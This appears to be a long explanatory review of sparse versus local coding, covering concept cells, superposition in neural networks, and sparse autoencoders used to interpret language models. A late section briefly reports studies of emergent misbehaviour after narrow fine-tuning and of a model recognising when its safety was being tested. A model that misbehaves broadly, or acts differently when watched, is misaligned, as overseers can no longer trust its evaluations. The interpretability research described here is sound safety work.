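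Roy's other argument is weaker. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (Roy, 2017) defines a localist unit as one whose activity has "meaning and interpretation" by itself. Concept cells have such a meaning, so Roy concludes that they cannot belong to a population code. But the letter units of the interactive activation model have clear meanings and still form a distributed code for words. Barwich's observation that concept cells respond to several things is therefore more relevant than whether a person can interpret them.

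Simon Thorpe takes a middle position in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, suggesting that the cortical areas that send input to the hippocampus contain both highly distributed and highly localist codes. He accepts that researchers find selective cells in patients too often for each to be dedicated to one thing. But a neuron might become very selective for a stimulus that recurs often if synapses that are active just before the neuron fires grow stronger. Its spontaneous firing could then drop almost to zero, which Thorpe thinks would let it keep a visual memory for decades without reactivation. Such cells would also be very hard to find with electrodes.

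### Telling a very sparse code from a local one

Magyar and Collins point out that researchers cannot test one neuron with a large fraction of everything a patient knows. Pooling results from many neurons is more practical. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things, and researchers find 50 neurons that each respond to at least one of them. They then test each neuron with pictures of 1,000 other things the patient knows, chosen at random. If every neuron responds to 0.1% of the 20,000 things, or 20, they should see about 48 further responses in total. If every neuron responds to only one thing, they should see none, apart from errors and weak responses to similar things. The criterion for a response would have to be strict, because one false response per 1,000 pictures would add 50 responses to the total.

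In the data that Rey and colleagues analysed, neurons that responded to two people seldom responded significantly more strongly to one than to the other. This counts against dedicated cells, because localists expect an Aniston cell to respond less to Kudrow than to Aniston. A localist could still say that such a neuron codes for a single memory involving both people, which Magyar and Collins consider possible. Researchers would therefore have to specify before the test what counts as one thing.

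Even a perfectly selective neuron might have no effect on recognition. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, compare such neurons to an indicator light that shows what a machine is doing but controls nothing. They cite recordings from 219 neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that were looking at pictures of trees and other things. A computer program used these recordings to classify whether a monkey was seeing a tree, and it was right 83% of the time. Its accuracy did not change significantly without the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things, but it fell greatly without 49 less selective neurons. However, the monkeys' brains may still use the 57 neurons, which were removed only from the data. Also, none of the 57 responded to every picture in its preferred category, so they were not tree cells in the localist sense.

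Removing all the cells for one thing would not distinguish a sparse code from a local one either. If each thing strongly activates a random 0.54% of the neurons, removing Aniston's cells would remove only about 0.54% of the cells for anything else. The person would seem to have lost only Aniston, as in a local code.

Removing the cells for 300 other things and then testing recognition of Aniston would be more informative. A local code would leave all of Aniston's cells intact, while the sparse code would lose about 80% of them. Nobody could do this experiment on a person, but researchers can do it on an artificial network.

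## How networks represent more features than they have neurons, 2018 to 2026

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network on as many inputs as they like, which no experiment on a brain allows, but they often still cannot tell what a unit represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that some units in image-recognition networks respond to one clear property, such as a curve, but that such units seem rare in large language models. When OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

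A neuron may respond to several features because a network's features do not line up with its neurons. The activations of n neurons define a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. Under the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions in that space, and they can point in any direction. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction Wᵢ, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, so a neuron with a nonzero component in several of these directions responds to several features. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this: a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step.

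Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether activations add up in this way in a network trained on images. They added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. Across ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, whereas adding the pictures' pixels did not improve the match. Pure addition leaves the binding problem unsolved, because "blue triangle and red square" gives the same sum as "red triangle and blue square".

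Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. By this definition, a feature would have a local code if the network had enough neurons.

### Word senses inside word vectors

Researchers used sparse coding to study words with several meanings. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that depends on which words tend to occur near it. "Tie" gets a single vector, although it can mean an item of clothing or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. In their model of how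 text is generated, each weight is that sense's share of the word's uses. If "tie" meant clothing in 70% of its uses and a drawn match in 30%, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3.

To test this, they merged each of many pairs of unrelated words into a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, then trained new vectors. With GloVe and 1,000 such pairs, the average cosine similarity between the invented words' vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. It was still 0.77 when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

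A real word's vector is harder to take apart, because infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the one for "tie". Arora and colleagues therefore made all words share one dictionary, so that the atom for the clothing sense of "tie" must also help represent "shoe" and "jacket". They ran sparse coding on vectors of 300 numbers, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. The words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" included "trousers" and "blouse"; "league" and "championship"; "goalless" and "equaliser"; "wires" and "cables"; and "soprano" and "baritone". The last atom or two for a word were often mistakes.

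They also had the program pick a word's true senses from a list of 20 candidates. When it chose four each time, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

This is good evidence that word vectors have a sparse structure. But a word vector summarises all the uses of a word, and a single use of "tie" rarely means both clothing and a drawn match. A network that processes a sentence or a picture has to represent several features at once, and their directions can then interfere.

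### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied this interference in tiny networks whose features they had chosen themselves. The set-up has four parts:

1. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. The network compresses the input to m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i.
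3. It then tries to rebuild the input with the same directions: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each output is the match between h and one direction, plus an adjustable bias. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
4. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had networks represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, the network did the same as long as the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. At high sparsity, all the features shared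 dimensions. The researchers call this sharing of dimensions superposition.

The loss for an input with one active feature of value 1 explains the change:

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first term falls when the network represents more features. The second, summed over all pairs of different features, is the loss from interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to this loss, and storing an extra feature never lowers the total loss. The ReLU removes the loss from negative overlap when only one feature is active.

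In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p. If it stores the two as +1 and −1, it errs only when both are active, because they cancel and it misses both, which gives an expected error of 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

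In the trained networks, a small change in a feature's sparsity or importance could abruptly switch it from not being represented to sharing dimensions with other features, or from sharing to having a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change, such as ice melting. When the networks had 30 dimensions for 400 equally important features, they arranged the features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. At other levels of sparsity, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons. The networks placed features that tended to occur together at right angles where possible, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly a quirk of the model.

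### Five features in two dimensions

Five equally important features that share two dimensions form a pentagon when each is active 5% of the time. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. The table shows the network's output if all directions have length 1 and every bias is −0.31.

| Active features | Match with directions 1 to 5 | Output after bias and ReLU |
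|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the bias and the ReLU remove all the interference. The network also recovers two neighbouring features correctly when they are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, it makes the worst kind of error. It misses both and outputs the absent feature 2, one of Földiák's ghosts.

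Such errors are rare if the features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs activate no features, 20% activate exactly one, and about 2% activate two or more. If each were active 50% of the time, 81% of inputs would activate two or more, and the pentagon would be useless.

Even when only one feature is active, the bias lowers its output from 1 to 0.69. Making every direction 1.2 times as long, with a bias of −0.45, restores a full-strength feature to 1, but a feature with the value 0.5 then comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as 0. Training produced a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions. The arrangement also depends on the features being about equally common. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them roughly 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was to drop it and store the other four as two opposite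 pairs.

### How many features fit

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives a more general answer. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that a list of N numbers, at most K of them nonzero, can be recovered exactly from on the order of K log(N/K) measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the N numbers, just as each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of features. The recovery method picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the measurements. This is the same penalty that selected the diagonal atom in the three-atom example.

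For 20 active features (K) out of 100,000 (N), K ln(N/K) is 170, before multiplying by a constant that the formula omits. Multiplying the total number of features by ten raises this value to 216, but doubling the number of active features instead raises it more, to 313.

The theorem assumes that no more than K features are active, that the decoder knows the weights, and that the weights map different sparse lists to clearly different measurements, as random weights usually do. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate why sparseness is needed. Red, green and blue are represented as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red, which is red at one third of full strength, then lands on the same point as salmon, which is full red mixed with two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them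 apart. If at most two of the three may be present, each point corresponds to only one colour.

The theorem also assumes a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas the next layer of a network starts with weighted sums. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many neurons are needed if each feature is read out by a single fixed weighted sum. When K features are active, each may disturb the readout of any other, so to keep the total error below ε, each overlap should be below about ε/K. With d neurons, random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be around K²/ε². Allowing for the largest overlaps among N features multiplies this by a factor of log N. Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions and readouts does much better, and that adding a bias and a nonlinear function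 such as the ReLU does not help much either. For a fixed K, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

These limits cover the worst case, in which the overlaps of all the active features add up instead of cancelling. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied both the worst and typical cases for the toy model's decoder, with features that are either present or absent. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the decoder can identify every set of up to about √d active features. If the active features are random, it almost always succeeds with up to about d/log N of them. For d = 10,000 neurons and N = 1 million features, that is 100 active features in the worst case and about 720 in the typical case, ignoring constants.

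### Sparse features on dense neurons

Superposition can make neurons look much less sparse than the features they represent. In the pentagon, each feature is active on 5% of inputs, but both neurons are active on 23%, because any active feature activates both (unless its direction lies exactly along one neuron's axis). The gap widens in larger networks. Suppose 10,000 features have random directions over 1,000 neurons, and 100 features are active at a time. Each neuron then adds up 100 small positive and negative contributions, so its activation follows a bell curve and is practically never zero. If we count positive values as active, the activity ratio is 0.01 for the features and 0.5 for the neurons. A physiologist recording from these neurons would call the code dense, and Field's kurtosis test would not reveal the sparseness of the features.

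According to the textbook-length *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sparse autoencoders rest on the hypothesis that dense activations are built from a few of many feature directions. The neurons take the place of the pixels in Olshausen and Field's model, and the sparse coefficients belong to features that have no neurons of their own. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

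The neurons need not be dense, and a network can learn a sparse code in the original sense, with features as the items. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature came to use five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

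The network shared its neurons among all the features only when training penalised large errors heavily. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. Suppose it can either make an error of 1 on half the features and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for dropping and 0.64 for sharing, so dropping is better. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the averages are 0.5 and 0.41, so sharing is better.

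Computing new features also takes more neurons than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about outputs that each indicate whether two particular inputs are both present. If few of these outputs are active at once, storing a million of them takes on the order of log 1,000,000 neurons. A network with a fixed number of layers that can be set to compute any such list needs on the order of thousands.

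### Polysemantic units without superposition

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, and superposition makes units polysemantic. But polysemantic units don't necessarily indicate superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case, in which the features' axes are rotated by 45 degrees, to argue that superposition has to be defined by directions. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can read every feature to a stated accuracy.

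Such a rotation is more likely in some parts of a network than in others. Where a network applies a function like the ReLU to each neuron separately, features are somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Word vectors have no such step, so features are no more likely to line up with their axes than with any other direction, and the axes are likely to be polysemantic.

Chance can also cause a neuron to respond to several features, even in a network with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can attach several features to the same neuron, and training that rewards sparse activity can leave them there, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) described by Shi and colleagues. A unit that seems to respond to several features may also represent one property that the researcher does not recognise, like the fibre in Barlow's imaginary relay that fires when exactly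 one of its two inputs does. People also find patterns easily. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction looked about as coherent as those for a trained neuron.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on the choice of features, much as the localists' claims depended on what counts as one thing. "Cat" and "car" seem like two features and "cat or car" like a mixture, but a network could in principle use either the separate features or the mixture. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) looks for a criterion based on how briefly a dictionary of features can describe the data. By analogy with ordinary words, if a dictionary is good, any other dictionary that has one fewer word and still describes every situation perfectly must sometimes use twice as many words to describe a situation.

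The main argument for superposition in language models is that writing text seems to require more concepts than a layer has neurons. This is plausible, but Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from the other causes. The cause matters because a rotation can give every feature its own axis if the axes are only rotated, but not if there are more features than neurons. That case requires an overcomplete dictionary.

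### From activations back to features

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, combine these strands into three steps. The 2025 preprint sets them out in detail:

1. A network trained to classify inputs represents the underlying variables of the data, such as which objects are present, up to a linear transformation. In other words, the activations are weighted sums of those variables.
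2. If the variables are sparse, sparse coding can undo the mixing.
3. Since nobody knows the true variables, tests of how well people understand the recovered features have to stand in for a direct check.

The first step rests on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, which explains how a highly nonlinear network can end up with features that simply add. The theorem holds for a certain model of how data arise and for a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. It also assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, so it covers rotated or otherwise mixed axes but not superposition.

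Compressed sensing requires the directions to be known, so it does not apply directly to the second step. In a trained network, the algorithm has to learn the directions from the activations, as Olshausen and Field's did from photographs. The formula K log(N/K) then indicates whether the activations hold enough information to recover the features, but it does not guarantee that a given method will find them.

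The third step assumes that true features are easier for people to understand than mixtures of them. In one test, a person sees several words that activate a feature, plus one that doesn't, and tries to spot the intruder. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study of word vectors in which sparse features scored 92% on such a test, compared with 46% for features from a standard method without sparseness. But the right answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the intruder is "android" if the feature is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems.

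## Sparse autoencoders and the features of language models, 2021 to 2026

Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the senses of "tie", but each word in their data had a single fixed vector. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a new vector for a word at every layer, based on the surrounding text. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to these vectors. The team included Bruno Olshausen, and the method closely followed the one he and Field had used on photographs.

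Each vector had 768 numbers and came from BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018. Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all the layers. As with photographs, the algorithm alternated between finding the coefficients and improving the atoms. It found the coefficients with FISTA, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error and shrinks them slightly after each adjustment.

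One atom came to represent "left" as a verb. At BERT's input, its strongest examples included "left wing" and "left hand", but by the fourth layer all of them were about leaving. On texts with hand-labelled parts of speech, the atom's coefficient alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5% (F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms). A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. Another atom responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as inches and then centimetres in brackets. None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern at the sixth layer, but 95.5% did at the tenth.

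FISTA needed up to 1,000 steps to find the coefficients for a batch of 200 vectors. That is slow for a dictionary with millions of atoms and a training set of billions of words.

### A network that guesses the coefficients

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates all the coefficients in one step. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) brought SAEs to wide attention.

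Researchers first run text through a language model and save its activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives one activation vector x. The SAE then works as follows:

1. The encoder compares x with a learned direction eᵢ for each latent, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ).
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's atom dᵢ by its activation and adds the results to a constant vector c: x′ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.
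3. Training adjusts the directions, biases, atoms and constant to reduce the loss L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ |dᵢ|.

Training the SAE does not change the language model. As in Olshausen and Field's objective, the first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises active coefficients. The second part is called an L1 penalty because it adds up absolute values. It includes |dᵢ|, the length of the atom, so that the SAE cannot lower the penalty just by making its atoms longer. Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the length of every atom at 1 and used the same directions for the encoder and decoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the basic design with separate encoder and decoder directions.

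An SAE's width is its number of latents. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE on vectors of 768 numbers from GPT-2. Its width was 16,896, or 22 times the length of each vector. On average, about 36 latents (0.2%) were active per token.

Another 11% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired. If a latent's output is zero for every input, small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't change it. Földiák's 1990 network avoided this problem by lowering the threshold of any unit that fired too rarely. The basic SAE has no such rule. O'Neill and colleagues gave dead latents new random directions every 15,000 training steps, but some still ended up dead.

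### What the first dictionaries contained

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

A language model scored how easy the latents were to interpret. It generated a short description of each latent from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied between latents. Among the first five in one dictionary, a latent for the letter W scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

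On average, latents from early layers scored much higher than individual units, random directions, or directions from principal or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well there, or that later features may be harder to describe from the input text alone.

A latent can have a clear description without affecting what the model does, so the researchers also removed latents from the activations to test their effect. One latent fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s". Other latents responded to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

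Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that the sparse autoencoder decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

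### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty silences some latents and makes the active ones too weak. Suppose one atom of length 1 fits the input perfectly with a coefficient of a, and the latent's activation is f. The loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 5 becomes 4.9, one of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and any below 0.1 becomes 0. SAE researchers call this effect feature suppression. Klindt and colleagues point out that it is the same shrinkage that the statistician Robert Tibshirani described for L1 penalties in 1996.

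Later designs control sparseness in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest matches and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparseness penalty. Researchers at OpenAI adopted this design in 2024, partly because it was easier to tune. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold. Matches above the threshold keep their full strength, and those below it become zero. Training penalises the number of active latents, not their strength. That number can therefore vary from token to token, whereas a TopK SAE uses the same k for every token.

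The three-atom example shows the difference. The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the input is (1, 1), and the encoder uses the atoms as its directions.

| Encoder | Activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1, 1, 1.41 | (2, 2) |
| ReLU, bias of −1.1 | 0, 0, 0.31 | (0.22, 0.22) |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 1.1 | 0, 0, 1.41 | (1, 1) |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0, 0, 1.41 | (1, 1) |

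Matching the input to each atom turns on all three latents, and the reconstruction is twice as bright as the input because the atoms overlap. Keeping only the largest match recovers the sparse answer. With a ReLU, a bias strong enough to silence the first two latents also removes most of the third one's activation. A longer atom could make up for this at only one level of brightness.

### What one-pass inference costs

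TopK succeeds in this example because a single atom accounts for the whole input. For the input (1, 0.5), the matches are 1, 0.5 and 1.06, while the sparse code is 0.5, 0 and 0.71. Keeping the two largest matches selects the right atoms, but their activations are too high, so the reconstruction is (1.75, 0.75).

An iterative method can correct this because it takes account of what earlier atoms have already explained. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which handles the same input in four steps:

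1. Choose the atom with the largest match, which is the diagonal.
2. Subtract its contribution, (0.75, 0.75), which leaves (0.25, −0.25).
3. Choose the atom with the largest positive match to this remainder, which is (1, 0).
4. Fit both coefficients together, which gives 0.5 and 0.71 and leaves no error.

A trained encoder can do better than the plain matches because its directions can differ from the atoms. For positive inputs (x, y), the exact coefficient of the first atom is ReLU(x − y), which one latent can compute. No single latent can compute the diagonal's coefficient, which depends on the smaller of x and y. An encoder with an extra layer can, because the smaller number equals x − ReLU(x − y).

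O'Neill and colleagues proved that this limit is general. An encoder that applies one linear map and then a simple nonlinear function will get some codes wrong if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, even when exact sparse coding can recover the features. The difference between the encoder's codes and those from exact sparse coding is called the amortisation gap, because an SAE spreads (amortises) the work of finding codes over all its inputs.

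In tests on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, sparse coding matched the true coefficients more than 10% better than an SAE. The results for GPT-2 were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues compared the SAE with an encoder that had an extra layer and with a locally competitive algorithm that took 100 steps per batch. The encoder with the extra layer reduced the error from 0.061 to 0.055 and used slightly fewer latents per token. It also raised the median interpretability score from about 0.6 to 0.83, but the share of dead latents doubled to 22%. The locally competitive algorithm had a larger error, 0.070, and its latents were about as interpretable as the SAE's. But its code was much sparser, and the researchers had not optimised the algorithm for data on this scale.

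Better inference helps little if the atoms are wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial data, including combinations of features absent from training. FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly when it was given the true atoms, even with 10,000 features. With an SAE's atoms, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning found good atoms for 100 features but failed with 5,000.

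They then applied both methods to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms each. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with codes from classical dictionary learning and 94.6% with codes from a TopK SAE. The difference comes from the atoms and the inference together.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that the benefit of iterative inference depends on the task. It cites an experiment on Pythia-160M in which slower inference gave more selective features, but warns that better reconstruction does not guarantee better results on other tests. One-pass inference therefore has a provable disadvantage, but in language models this is hard to separate from the effect of imperfect atoms. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that one-pass inference is most attractive when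 the dataset is large and the dictionary is much wider than the activations, as in the largest experiments of 2024.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear in 2023 whether SAEs would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Each had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The last column of the table excludes dead latents.

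| Latents | Dead | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many in use. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. Some of these latents may have worked but fired very rarely. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens on average has about a 90% chance of not firing in such a sample, much as a selective neuron may not respond if the experimenter never shows its preferred picture. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

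They found that the loss fell approximately as a power law as training compute increased, so they could estimate from smaller runs how long to train the largest SAE. They also found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be before it got its own latent.

In the same year, OpenAI's Leo Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues report that Gao's team also found regular improvements with scale. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection with SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 2 models.

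#### From examples to steering

One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's widest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the passages that activated it most mentioned the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also took about 1,000 passages that activated the latent at different strengths and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each one matched the bridge, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). The passages with the strongest activations matched well. Those with weak activations were less specific and included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks.

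This test starts from passages that activate the latent, so it cannot measure how often the latent fails to activate on text about the bridge. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The latent had a higher average activation than any other latent on every sentence. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

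To test whether the latent affects the model's behaviour, the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing the activation in this way in effect adds a large multiple of the latent's atom to the residual stream, a technique called steering.

This is evidence that the direction influences what the model writes about, but ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. A latent for programming errors gave more specific evidence because steering worked both ways. It fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code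 would have given without the fault.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered individual neurons. They took a random sample of latents from the narrowest dictionary and found that 82% of them had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

### What laboratories do with dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, laboratories have used dictionaries to study how a model reaches an answer and how training changes the model. They often use transcoders for the first purpose. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of part of the network from that part's input, so its sparse latents describe a step of the computation.

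In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Latents for Texas became active before the model output "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of latents for California, the model output "Sacramento".

Comparing a model before and after training is called model diffing. OpenAI researchers used it in 2025 to study why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area also made it behave badly in others. They looked for SAE latents that had become more active and found one associated with morally questionable characters in text. Steering the original model towards this latent caused similar bad behaviour, and steering the retrained model away from it reduced that behaviour. Anthropic used SAE latents in a similar way that year to study whether Claude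 Sonnet 4.5 recognised when its safety was being tested.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, after simpler methods outperformed them at detecting harmful requests. In December it still released a new set of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.

Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey also lists monitoring for particular concepts and removing specific knowledge as applications of recovered features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers crosscoders, which learn shared latents for several layers, much as Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all of BERT. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of this kind are good enough to deal with the most serious failures of AI systems.

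### Local for features, sparse for inputs

By the standard definitions, an SAE's code is meant to be local for single features, but it is distributed for whole inputs. Each latent should represent one feature, so the bridge latent should represent only the bridge. A sentence about the bridge also activates latents for its grammar, language and subject, so the whole input is represented by a sparse pattern of latents. The model's own units represent the same input more densely. In GPT-2, about 36 of 16,896 latents describe a vector in which practically all 768 values are nonzero.

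The method has not yet achieved its aim of a localist description. Page's definition requires at least one unit for every familiar item, and Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete. Later research also found that one feature can split into several latents and that the latents an autoencoder learns can depend on its random starting weights.

The bridge latent can still be local even though it responds weakly to other landmarks. Bowers would say that a unit can respond to one thing while coding for another. Deciding what counts as one item is harder. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent in the narrowest dictionary that responds to famous sights in general, including the Sistine Chapel, the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge. It is local for "tourist attraction" but not for any one of these sights. The same question of what counts as one item arises for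 the human neuron that responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa.

The activity ratio of an SAE also depends on researchers' choices, such as the size of the dictionary. With 300 active latents, the ratio would be 0.03% in the narrowest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.0009% in the widest. These figures are therefore not comparable with the estimate that 0.2% to 1% of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to a typical object.

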